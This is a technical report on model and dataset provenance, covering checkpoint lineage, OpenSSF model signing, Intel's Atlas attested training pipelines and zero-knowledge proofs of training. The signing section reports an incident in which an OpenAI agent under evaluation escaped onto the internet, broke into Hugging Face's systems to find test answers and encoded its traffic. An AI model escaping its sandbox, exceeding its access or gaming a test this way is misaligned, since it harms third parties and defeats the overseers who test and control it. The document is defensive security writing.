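A path can be ambiguous even if nobody overwrites anything, because the folder may hold several checkpoints. The institute ran CPT with two software packages, including Huawei's MindSpeed. According to Huawei Cloud's *Resumable Training*, a MindSpeed-LLM output folder contains weights from several points in the run, and users choose which to load by editing a text file. Two SFT runs could therefore have the same load path but different starting weights. This matters because the institute compared intermediate CPT checkpoints before choosing one. Appendix D describes this link only by path, although the saved configuration may also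 identify the step.

NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge, another training package, works similarly. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing* tells users to give the main folder as the load path. The software then loads the latest checkpoint in that folder unless they specify a step. If it finds no checkpoint, it starts from random weights by default. Engineers would probably notice that from the poor early results, but they could easily miss that the software had loaded an older checkpoint.

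When someone resumes training an adapter, the step setting does not apply to the base model. Megatron Bridge always loads the latest or release checkpoint of the base, so if that folder contains a newer checkpoint, the adapter could resume on a base it was not trained on.

### What a careless or dishonest operator could change

Appendix D mentions no content digest or signature at any stage. The institute describes the system as lightweight, and it should work well for engineers who want to find the settings behind a score. But the institute's claim of "a verifiable chain from training data to scores" seems too strong, because a reader can check that the manifests refer to one another but can't tell from them whether the weights are the ones described.

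| What happens | Recorded link | Would a SHA-256 digest of the weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| A second CPT run overwrites the checkpoint | `path_match` | Yes, the new weights would not match |
| An engineer replaces deployed weights but leaves the manifest | `exact_manifest` | Yes, the new weights would not match |
| An engineer moves the CPT checkpoint before SFT | `missing` | Yes, a match would restore the link |
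| An operator edits both copies of a manifest to name a different CPT run | `exact_manifest` | No, the weights have not changed |

Adding digests would take little compute compared with the training. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 3.2 terabytes, which a machine that hashes one gigabyte per second would process in about 53 minutes. Splitting the files among several machines would shorten that time.

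To expose the false CPT run, the institute would need signatures made with a key the operator cannot use. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about a training run's datasets, code, software environment and settings. The claims are tied to the digest of the resulting artifact instead of its path. An operator who controls both the training job and the key could still sign a false claim.

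### Identifying a dataset by its Git commit

AWS's *End-to-end lineage with DVC and Amazon SageMaker AI MLflow apps* describes a way to identify training data by its contents. DVC (Data Version Control) is an open-source tool that extends Git to large files. MLflow keeps the settings, results and models of training runs.

AWS demonstrates the pattern on CIFAR-10, a public dataset of small labelled images. A SageMaker job prepares a sample of the images, and DVC stores them in S3 under names based on their MD5 digests. DVC writes a digest of the whole folder to a file called `dataset.dvc`, which the job commits to Git. Changing any of the data changes the commit ID, as with Hugging Face's pointer files. A training job fetches the dataset for that commit, fine-tunes a small image model and saves the commit ID in its MLflow run as `data_git_commit_id`.

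In one of AWS's screenshots, a run called train-v2.0-01-28-26_1445 has produced version 4 of a model named CIFAR10-MobileNetV3. If an endpoint serves that version, an engineer can trace it in three steps:

1. Look up version 4 in the MLflow registry, which links to the training run.
2. Read `data_git_commit_id` in the run.
3. Check out that commit and run `dvc pull`, which downloads the dataset from S3. For this version it has about 4,500 training images.

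In SageMaker's own lineage graph, the March and April files in conversations/ shared a node because they had the same address. With DVC, each version would have its own commit, and the April upload would leave the March files in place because DVC stores changed contents under a new name.

MD5's weakness matters here mainly if an attacker supplied some of the data. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest as one the attacker did not help create, so the digest still protects data the team created itself. The team should recompute the digests after downloading.

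AWS extends the pattern to individual records, using a set of chest scans as an example. The training job saves a manifest in the MLflow run that lists every scan with its patient's ID. In the demonstration, one patient withdraws consent. The next dataset leaves out that patient's scans, and a search of the manifests finds the patient's ID only in the one for the first model. The search would miss a copy of a scan filed under another ID. AWS warns that the search reads the manifest of every run, so companies with many runs need a separate index.

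### What the job actually read

The training script writes `data_git_commit_id` itself, so it could fetch the dataset for one commit and train on another, and the MLflow run would look the same. This can happen by accident if an engineer adds a second data source and forgets to log it. For the base model, AWS's sample code logs the architecture's name, mobilenet_v3_small, but the settings it prints include no revision or digest for the pretrained weights.

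SageMaker's managed MLflow copies registered models into the SageMaker Model Registry, and AWS's *Govern models with MLflow and Amazon SageMaker AI Model Registry sync* reports that the sync now includes their lineage. This makes the history easier for an approver to find, but a wrong commit ID in MLflow would be copied too.

AWS acknowledges that DVC and MLflow "aren't tamper-evident on their own". It recommends S3 Object Lock to protect the stored files and CloudTrail to log access to them. DVC names objects by digest, so if the team has turned on logging of object reads, a CloudTrail entry shows which contents somebody requested with the job's credentials. The training script cannot alter that entry.

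Such a log would make a false commit ID much harder to defend, but it would not show what the job did with the files or whether it used other files. Network isolation would block other online sources but also stop the script from fetching the data with Git and DVC. Stronger proof requires a record of the job's execution that the script cannot forge, such as one backed by the processor's hardware.

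### Registering old runs

The Shenzhen institute's tools can also add runs that finished before the provenance system existed. An engineer points the tools at an old run's configuration files, checkpoint folder or converted weights, and the run appears on the dashboard alongside newer ones. This helps engineers compare results over time, even if the history is incomplete.

Registering a run after the fact gives weaker evidence because the tools record the files as they are on the day of registration. Suppose an SFT run finished in January and an engineer registers it in July. Somebody may have edited the configuration or overwritten the checkpoint in between, and a digest computed in July cannot show that the file is the one from January. There may be no record of which version of Huawei's processor software the run used. If two old CPT folders could be the parent, the engineer may have to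 guess between them.

None of the four confidence levels is reserved for links added later, so an old run with matching paths would presumably get `path_match`, just like a run recorded at the time. Each manifest should therefore include both the run date and the registration date.

An operator could backdate an ordinary manifest, so some systems keep proof of its age elsewhere. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes combining the hashes of datasets, code, settings and models into one value, called a Merkle root, and publishing it on a distributed ledger. An entry made in January would show that the record existed then. For a run registered in July, the institute would need other evidence from January, such as a stored version of the checkpoint with an upload date before the SFT run started.

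## Signing a model independently of the hub: OpenSSF Model Signing

The team's records of its base model all start with a digest or commit ID from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities when the agent escaped onto the internet. It apparently attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

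Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the hub), and had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean.

### How Hugging Face checked

Hugging Face followed on 27 July with a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agent had entered through the software that processes datasets and later gained write access to the company's source code. According to noze's summary of that account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a review of the source code found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and the published container images and packages matched their expected digests.

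The finding about public models seems to rest on different evidence, a reconstruction from logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, mostly from logs the agent had left on another machine, and compared them with its own platform's logs. According to this reconstruction, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold answers to the test. Neither Schneier nor noze mentions comparing the models' files with digests saved before the attack.

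The conclusion is probably right, since the agent was looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter anyone's model. But that conclusion depends on how complete and readable the logs were. The agent had encoded much of its traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they could decode the traffic. No outside investigator had confirmed the findings when noze wrote its summary.

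Comparing a downloaded model with the digest on its page can't show whether someone has replaced the weights, because an attacker who can replace them in the repository can also commit a matching digest. A previously saved digest or pinned commit would expose the change, but someone downloading the model for the first time has neither. That person needs evidence from outside the hub, such as a signature made with a key that was never stored there.

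### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for such signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how it works:

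1. The software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, using SHA-256 or another hash function called BLAKE2.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files.
4. It signs the statement and places the statement and signature together in an envelope, so that they can't become separated.
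5. It adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate, and saves everything as one file, called `model.sig` by default.

This file is a detached bundle, stored beside the model without changing the model's own files. Their digests therefore still match those on the hub, and software that doesn't support signatures can still load the model.

An OMS signature covers the complete manifest, so verification fails if a user mixes files from different versions. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat objects that it would allow such mixing. Version 1's tokenizer and version 2's weights would each have a valid signature, although the publisher never released them together. Packing the model into one archive and signing that would also be simpler, but users would have to download the whole archive again after a one-line change to a configuration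 file.

### A model with three files

Suppose the publisher of the team's base model signs a folder with three files. The manifest might contain these entries, with invented digests shortened to four characters:

| Path | Digest |
|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1e |
| model.safetensors | a93c |
| tokenizer.json | 07f2 |

The team downloads the folder and the bundle. Its software checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files in the folder and compares their paths and digests with those in the manifest.

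| What happened after signing | What the comparison finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Three matching entries | Succeeds |
| Somebody altered one byte of model.safetensors | A different digest at that path | Fails |
| Somebody added a file called modeling.py | A path that is not in the manifest | Fails |
| Somebody renamed tokenizer.json to tokenizer-old.json | One listed path missing and one unlisted path present | Fails |
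| Somebody deleted config.json | A listed path missing | Fails |

The added file doesn't change the three original digests, so the team will catch it only if its software compares the whole folder with the manifest, not just the listed files. This matters because some models load custom Python code from their own folder. Renaming files doesn't change their bytes either, but programs choose which files to load by name, so swapping two names can change what the model does.

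An attacker can't fix the mismatch by editing the manifest, because the signature also covers the manifest. Red Hat demonstrates what happens when a file is deleted, using IBM's language model Granite. After verification succeeded, Red Hat deleted `config.json` and ran the same command again, which returned "Signature mismatch".

Signing the whole folder can also cause false alarms. Red Hat removes the hidden `.git` folder before signing because otherwise the manifest would list Git's internal files, which users who downloaded the model without Git would not have. A team that copied only the weights to S3 would also be missing files listed in the manifest, so it could not verify the model as a whole. It could still check the manifest's signature and compare the digest of its weights with the one listed there. S3's batch job can compute this digest if the publisher used ordinary SHA-256.

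### Keys, certificates and logins

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) lists several ways to sign a model. The methods differ mainly in how a user links the signature to a publisher.

| Publisher signs with | User must know beforehand | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A key pair | The publisher's public key | A bare key has no name attached, and the publisher must protect the private key for years |
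| A self-signed certificate | That exact certificate | Only the publisher vouches for the name in it |
| A certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate and the publisher's name | The user has to trust the authority |
| A Sigstore login | The publisher's identity and login provider | Anyone who takes over the account can sign |

Sigstore is a free signing service, and its developers recommend it as the default for models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a publisher uses it. An engineer logs in through a provider such as GitHub, which issues a token confirming the engineer's identity. An automated training job can use a workload identity assigned by the platform it runs on. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so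 the publisher has no long-lived private key that a thief could steal.

A user may want to check the signature years after the certificate expires. Sigstore therefore records each signing event in Rekor, a transparency log. The bundle contains proof of the log entry and its time, which shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

A company can also monitor the log to detect a rogue insider releasing models as if the company had signed them. The log accepts any entry with a valid certificate, so the company has to watch for entries under its identities and investigate the ones it does not recognise. Users may already have downloaded the model by then, so monitoring does not prevent such releases, although Sigstore's developers write that it does.

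### Whose signature to expect

An attacker who controls a repository can delete the publisher's bundle, alter the weights and sign the result under a different identity. The new signature is mathematically valid, so to catch the substitution, the team has to specify whose signature it expects. In Red Hat's example, the command that verifies Granite specifies the email address foo@example.com and GitHub's login service. The login service matters as well as the address, because another service might let someone sign in with the same address without checking that they own it.

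The person who signed Granite in this example had only downloaded it from Hugging Face. Anyone can sign someone else's model this way, and it can be useful. For example, the team could sign its S3 copy after checking it, so that its engineers can detect later changes. But a customer who saw only "Verification succeeded" might wrongly assume that IBM had signed the files.

The team should get the expected identity from a source other than the page that hosts the model, such as the publisher's own website or a contract. It also needs a rule for missing signatures. If its software loads unsigned models without raising an error, an attacker can avoid verification by deleting `model.sig`.

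In the hypothetical clinic example, someone who registered the abandoned DentalAI name could upload a model but could not sign it as DentalAI's release engineer. If the clinic required that engineer's signature, the deployment would fail, even on a first download.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. These models have a "Signed" badge, and NVIDIA's command-line tool lists which versions have signatures. Customers still have to verify the models themselves by downloading the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then passing all three to the OMS software.

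NVIDIA instructs customers to download the certificate from NGC's own servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. The check would then succeed for new customers but fail for those who had saved the original certificate. To make the signature independent of the catalog, NVIDIA would need to also publish the certificate or its digest somewhere else.

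OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different design, which Google prototyped on Kaggle. Authors upload models as usual, and Kaggle signs each one in the background using the author's Kaggle identity. Kaggle then verifies the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check in a notebook or on their own machines. The case study claims that OMS is integrated into Kaggle, but it also calls the work an experiment, and HiddenLayer described Google as prototyping it.

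This is much easier for authors, and it would help users tell a model from Meta's account apart from an impostor's. However, it makes the hub responsible for confirming who the author is. noze reports that during the July intrusion, the agent found a key in Hugging Face's systems that let it create valid identity tokens. An attacker who obtained the key behind Kaggle's author identities could get Sigstore certificates in any author's name. The forged signatures would appear in Rekor, but ordinary users would just see a signed model.

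If the certificate identified an author only by account name, a stranger who registered that name after the author gave it up might be able to sign as the author. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had a related weakness. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a security report showing that npm's publishing permissions referred to a code repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. A hub that issues identities should base them on an ID it never reassigns.

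Publishers can upload a signature bundle to Hugging Face with their model files, since a repository can hold any file. But in April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Hugging Face or Kaggle showed whether an uploaded model matched what its training had produced. That same month, Red Hat listed Hugging Face integration as a future possibility. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, published a guide to signing AI artifacts that covers maturity levels and NVIDIA's experience.

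| Service | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NGC | NVIDIA, for models it publishes | The customer |
| Kaggle | Kaggle on the author's behalf, in the 2025 prototype | Kaggle, and optionally the user |
| Hugging Face | Publishers who choose to | The user; a default check is unconfirmed |
| Vertex AI, Azure and SageMaker | Whoever published or copied the model | The customer; a default check is unconfirmed |

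For the last two rows, the team should assume as of October 2026 that nobody checks the signature unless the team does. Optional checks tend to protect few people. For example, RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, has an old signing scheme, but its installer checks those signatures only when a user adds an option to the command. According to Nesbitt, RubyGems' own guide describes the scheme as rarely used.

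### Hashing large models on the GPU

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it as an input to another model. Each check requires hashing every file again. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) argues that the time this takes pushes users to choose between speed and security. In the paper's tests, GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, and many models are now much larger.

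Part of the problem is that SHA-256 has to process a file in order. A graphics processor (GPU) can run thousands of calculations at once, but not when each step needs the result of the previous one.

Sentry instead uses a Merkle tree. It cuts the model's weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes all the blocks independently. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one digest remains. For four blocks, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining end to end:

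Root = H( H( H(block 1) ‖ H(block 2) ) ‖ H( H(block 3) ‖ H(block 4) ) )

If the team's weights took up 14 GiB in memory, Sentry would divide them into about 1.8 million blocks and need 21 rounds of pairing. The GPU can do the work within each round in parallel.

A model's layers aren't usually next to each other in GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried several ways of reading them. One first copies all the layers into a continuous block, which temporarily doubles the memory the model needs. Another hashes each layer separately and combines the hashes. The method that was fastest in most tests reads each layer in place, using a table of addresses.

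On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, Sentry's fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as the same hash function on a CPU, with the largest gain coming from SHA-3. With SHA-256, which hubs and OMS commonly use, the gain across all of Sentry's methods was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions that speed up SHA-256. The six models tested were small by current standards, the largest being GPT2-XL, so the results don't show how Sentry would perform on a model spread across many GPUs.

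Sentry's digest can't be checked against the SHA-256 on a Hugging Face page, because it covers the weights in memory instead of the file on disk and, like S3's composite checksums, depends on the block size. A publisher would therefore have to sign a Sentry digest as well as, or instead of, the usual ones. The check happens after the weights reach the GPU, so it also catches changes to the files on the user's own disk. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the check is secure. An attacker who controls it could presumably make the software report success for any weights.

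The version that hashes each layer separately could also help trace lineage. Engineers sometimes freeze most of a model's layers during fine-tuning and change only the rest. The frozen layers keep their digests, so an investigator could see that most of the fine-tuned model matches a signed base model. A digest of the whole file cannot show this partial match.

### Checking a dataset while training on it

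Training software normally shuffles its data, which changes an ordinary digest of the whole dataset. Sentry avoids this by using a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of the individual records:

Dataset digest = ( h(record 1) + h(record 2) + … + h(record k) ) mod q

Here h is the hash function applied to one record, and "mod q" means keeping the remainder after division by q. The order of the records doesn't affect the sum.

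Suppose the digest is a single number and q is 65,536. Three records with hash values of 40,000, 30,000 and 10,000 add up to 80,000, and dividing by q leaves a remainder of 14,464, which is the digest. If the publisher withdraws the second record, it subtracts 30,000 from the digest to get -15,536, then adds 65,536 to get the new digest. The result is 50,000, the sum of the two remaining values. The publisher can update and re-sign the digest this way without rehashing the rest of the dataset. Sentry's real digest consists of 32 such numbers.

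If the training data comes from several publishers, Sentry keeps a separate running sum for each and compares it with that publisher's signed digest at the end. Gan and Ghodsi report that authenticating datasets this way was up to 180 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. They tested it on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and HellaSwag, a collection of short texts.

The sum is complete only after the job has read every record, so a tampered record can influence the weights before the check fails, and the team would have to discard that training run. If a job stops early, the sum is never completed and can't be checked. For a dataset that fits on disk, verifying the files before training and using Sentry as a second check would be safer.

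### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who signed a model and exactly which bytes they signed, but not how the model was made. For example, Llama 3.1 has NVIDIA's "Signed" badge, but Meta trained it. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature doesn't show what happened to the weights before then.

Signing earlier would cover more of the model's history. Sigstore's developers want the training job to sign its output, so verification would fail if the model changed on the way to the hub. Even then, the signature would not show which dataset or base model the job used. Maruseac and Wickens's team plans to let publishers add such details to the bundle, but a publisher could sign incorrect ones. Stronger evidence about training requires signed statements from the system that ran the job.

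Verification also fails after the team quantizes the model or converts its file format, as it should, because the publisher never signed the new files. The team can sign them itself, but its customers then have to trust its claim about which model the files came from, unless it also keeps the original files and their bundle for someone else to check.

An old signature remains valid after the publisher releases a better version. If version 2 fixes a serious fault in version 1, an attacker who controls the hub could still serve version 1 with its genuine bundle, and the signature check would succeed. The team can prevent this by recording the manifest's digests or pinning the revision it wants.

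The hardest case is an attacker who signs as the publisher. With a key pair, the attacker needs to steal the private key. With Sigstore, the attacker needs the publisher's login or control of the automated workflow that signs its models. Somebody else could also gain control of an email address by registering its domain after it expires. In each case the files verify correctly, because the software can check only the identity, not who is using it.

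This happened with a Python package from Ultralytics, a company that makes computer-vision models. Nesbitt recounts that in December 2024 attackers compromised the package's release workflow, and the first malicious versions came out with valid attestations. The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload more versions without attestations. The difference helped investigators tell which releases had come through the workflow and which through the token, but anyone who had accepted every package with a valid attestation would have installed the first batch.

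## Attested training pipelines: Intel's Atlas

A publisher's signature covers the finished weights, so it can be valid even if the model wasn't trained as claimed. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a paper from Intel Labs, proposes recording the training job itself. In this design, every step that changes a model or dataset ends with a signed record called a transformation attestation. It contains the digests of the input and output files, and a report from the processor identifying the software that ran.

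If the team's fine-tuning job had such an attestation, a customer could trace the deployed weights to a particular dataset and base model without relying on the team's notes. SageMaker's lineage graph and the Shenzhen institute's manifests record similar links, but the operators of those systems can rewrite the records.

### Who might cheat

Spoczynski and colleagues assume that hubs, training providers and the producers of models and datasets may all be dishonest. A training provider could poison a dataset while cleaning it, or skip part of an expensive job to save money. A hub could offer a model with another model's signature. A producer could leave a dataset off its list of inputs to evade a regulation. A hub and a training provider could also collude, with one supplying a bad input and the other accepting it.

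Atlas requires its users to trust two services. A transparency service keeps the attestations and a list of known good digests, which Spoczynski and colleagues call golden values. A verification service checks artifacts against these records on behalf of a customer or regulator. The researchers expect model vendors to run some of the transparency services. If a vendor kept the log for its own model, customers would have to trust the party they were checking, so a sceptical customer should prefer an independent log.

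The design also trusts the processor, so it excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. This is a significant gap because the training provider is a potential attacker and usually keeps the machines on its own premises.

### From digests to a chain

A program called the attestation client runs alongside the training job on the provider's machines. It measures (computes a digest of) every artifact the job takes in or produces.

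The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a running program and can report which program was loaded. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) isolates a whole virtual machine, so even the provider's administrators should be unable to read or change its memory. The system hashes the firmware and software as they load, and the processor can authenticate these hashes with a key rooted in the hardware. Anyone who knows the expected hashes can check whether the expected software started.

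When the job ends, the client signs the digests, settings and hardware report together, using a key generated in the trusted execution environment. It also includes the digest of each input's own attestation. Writing H for the hash function and A for an attestation:

A(output) = Sign( H(inputs), H(output), settings, hardware report, H(A(input 1)), H(A(input 2)), … )

These embedded digests form the chain. Suppose the team cleans its dataset, fine-tunes the base model on it and quantizes the result. With invented digests shortened to four characters, the three attestations would contain:

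| Step | Inputs | Output | Embedded attestation | Digest of this attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Raw data 81d4 | Clean data 5c20 | None | 3f9b |
| Fine-tuning | Clean data 5c20, base model a93c | Tuned weights d617 | 3f9b | 70ea |
| Quantizing | Tuned weights d617 | Quantized weights 2b58 | 70ea | c4f1 |

Suppose an attacker replaces the clean data with a poisoned copy, whose digest is e7f1, before fine-tuning starts. The result depends on what else the attacker controls.

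- If the attacker controls only the storage, the client measures e7f1 where it expected 5c20, and verification fails before training.
- If the training provider cooperates and uses the file anyway, an honest client lists e7f1 as an input. The cleaning attestation lists 5c20 as its output, so a customer tracing the quantized weights backwards finds the break. The provider could alter the client to write 5c20 instead, but if the client runs inside the isolated environment, the hashes in the hardware report would change.
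- If the provider edits the cleaning attestation to list e7f1, its signature fails. Its own digest also changes, so it no longer matches the 3f9b embedded in the next attestation.
- If the attacker poisons the raw data before the cleaning job, every attestation is genuine and consistent. The customer would notice only by already expecting raw data with the digest 81d4.

The transparency service stores the attestations in an append-only Merkle tree. Each new entry goes into the next free position, and changing an old entry would change the digest at the root. The service can keep one large tree, or give each pipeline its own tree and embed the root of an earlier pipeline's tree in a later pipeline's tree. Separate trees make it easier to control who sees which records.

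The verification service then works in three stages:

1. It checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the artifact's digest matches its golden value.
2. It uses the hardware reports to check that the expected software and operations ran.
3. It follows the chain back as far as the customer's policy requires.

Nobody can compute the golden value of newly trained weights in advance, because rerunning the training job would usually produce different weights. The value has to come from the job that produced them. The first stage therefore protects the weights after training, and the customer depends on the second stage for evidence about the training itself.

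A customer can check the chain without receiving the dataset or the weights, because the chain contains only digests and descriptions. The producer can also encrypt its artifacts before uploading them to a hub. Both help companies that want to show where a model came from but consider their training data a trade secret.

### The prototype

Spoczynski and colleagues built their prototype around Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine learning pipelines. Their client is a sidecar, a separate container that runs beside the job, so they did not have to make major changes to the pipelines they tested. The client reads Kubeflow's metadata about runs and artifacts and gets hardware reports from TDX.

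The client writes its records as manifests in C2PA, a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity whose first users included photographers and journalists. Support for models was poor, so the researchers wrote their own library of about 2,300 lines. They also extended Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, to check a manifest's signatures and measurements before accepting it.

The prototype departs from the design by making the verification service part of the sidecar, "for ease of implementation". The service therefore runs on the machines of the training provider it should be checking. A customer would need a separate verifier.

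It is also unclear how well the prototype would catch undeclared inputs. If a training script downloaded a base model by name, as in the SageMaker example, the download might not appear in Kubeflow's metadata. Spoczynski and colleagues write that the log lets verifiers detect undeclared dependencies, but they don't describe testing this. In their security analysis, they explain how Atlas should counter each threat but don't report trying any attacks.

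Intel's researchers tested the Atlas prototype on two fine-tuning pipelines. One used a variant of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The other used BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions built on the small language models Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half.

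The researchers call these measurements preliminary and plan more extensive ones. They report percentages without running times or dataset sizes. The low overhead is plausible, since they cite earlier work that ran Llama 2 inside Intel's trusted execution environments with an overhead below 10%. But the results give little indication of the overhead of a large training run on many machines.

### Training on GPUs

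TDX protects software on the main processor, while the team would fine-tune its 7-billion-parameter model on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues say Atlas secures data transfers between the processor and the GPUs, but acknowledge a gap in attestation for GPUs and other accelerators. A customer could learn which program sent work to the GPUs but would have no signed evidence about the GPUs themselves, which do nearly all the arithmetic.

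Training across several machines is also future work for Atlas. Each machine would need its own trusted execution environment, and the machines would have to verify one another before exchanging weight updates.

GPU hardware has begun to fill the first gap. NVIDIA's H100 can produce a signed report about itself in its confidential-computing mode. Proposed attestation formats have been slower to include GPUs. A 2026 draft by Tsyrulnikov on signed receipts for a model's answers covers only Intel TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and leaves GPU attestation out of scope.

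### An individual draft at the IETF

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives, and includes an H100 report in an example. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the document to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The "Standards Track" label in its header reflects the author's intention. The IETF considers it inappropriate to cite drafts except as "work in progress". This one expired on 2 October 2026, and no newer version seems to have replaced it.

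Two of its ideas would still be useful in a system like Atlas. The first is a quantization record containing the digests of the original weights, the quantized weights and the quantization program. It also lists how much each layer's weights changed, so a verifier can reject a file if one layer changed by a suspiciously large amount. This record would document the laptop quantization that was missing from SageMaker's graph.

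The second is a Merkle tree over the digests of all the training documents. The producer signs the root and can later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. A recall usually requires proof that a withdrawn document was not in the collection. The proposed tree doesn't provide a short proof of absence, so the producer would have to show all the digests or find another method.

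The training job is the weakest link in Sharif's chain, which includes a hardware report for the deployed model but none for training. The record for the weights contains the digest of the record for the training data, and the producer signs both. A producer could therefore train on one dataset, name another and sign a chain in which every signature and digest is correct. Atlas's hardware report makes this considerably harder.

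### Deciding what to admit

Attestations protect a team only if something blocks artifacts that lack them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, whose signed training claims came up earlier, proposes a promotion gate, a checkpoint that an artifact must pass before the team can use it for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

Besides the training claims, the gate looks for release claims about how to use the artifact safely. These include its digest, its file format, whether it contains custom code, the results of security scans, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* describes four checks:

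1. Check the file format and block unsafe ways of loading the file.
2. Verify any signatures and attestations.
3. Scan the packages and files for malicious code.
4. For high-risk artifacts, optionally use reports from tools that watch the artifact run, for example for unexpected network connections.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and saves the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model and tokenizer from a public hub. The download has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines it and lists possible fixes, such as repackaging the files in a safer format or supplying a signature. If a sandbox test then shows an unexpected network connection, the team can block the artifact.

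Like the clinic's signature check, the gate could stop a model uploaded under an abandoned name. However, many legitimate models are unsigned. If the gate quarantined all of them, the team's engineers would spend much of their time reviewing harmless files and might start approving exceptions by habit.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper and reports no measurements. It describes a plan to test the gate against a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with deliberately inserted backdoors, measuring delays, false alarms and how often people make exceptions. Coverage would be the share of attack steps at which at least one rule is triggered. This could make the gate look better than it is, because a missing signature on a backdoored model might trigger a rule without anyone discovering the backdoor.

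### Proving the arithmetic instead of trusting the processor

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the processor or the people with physical access to it. It would let a verifier confirm that certain weights result from running a declared training procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing the private information behind that claim. A commitment fixes the data without revealing it, so the trainer can't substitute other data later.

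The verifier can check the work without repeating it because random tests catch false results. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C. The verifier picks a list of random numbers, r, and compares C × r with A × (B × r). For large matrices, this takes much less work than multiplying A by B.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and let the trainer claim that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (2, 3), both calculations give (104, 236). If the trainer had changed the 50 to 51, C × r would be (104, 239), and the verifier would reject it. The trainer has to commit to C before learning r, because a trainer that knew r could construct a false C that passes.

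Practical systems apply the same idea to polynomials, which lets them check hidden values. Some operations in a language model don't reduce to addition and multiplication, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The trainer proves it computed these correctly by showing that its values appear in a public table of correct results.

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it takes far longer, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times for earlier systems. Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, and ZKAudit needs 328 seconds for a step of a 3.5-million-parameter model. After committing to its data and weights, a ZKAudit trainer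 can also answer an auditor's later questions about them with a proof.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) handled much larger models in *zkLoRA* by proving only the training of an adapter, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. They tested six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Proving a single step on a single training example took between 122 and 249 seconds. Creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds.

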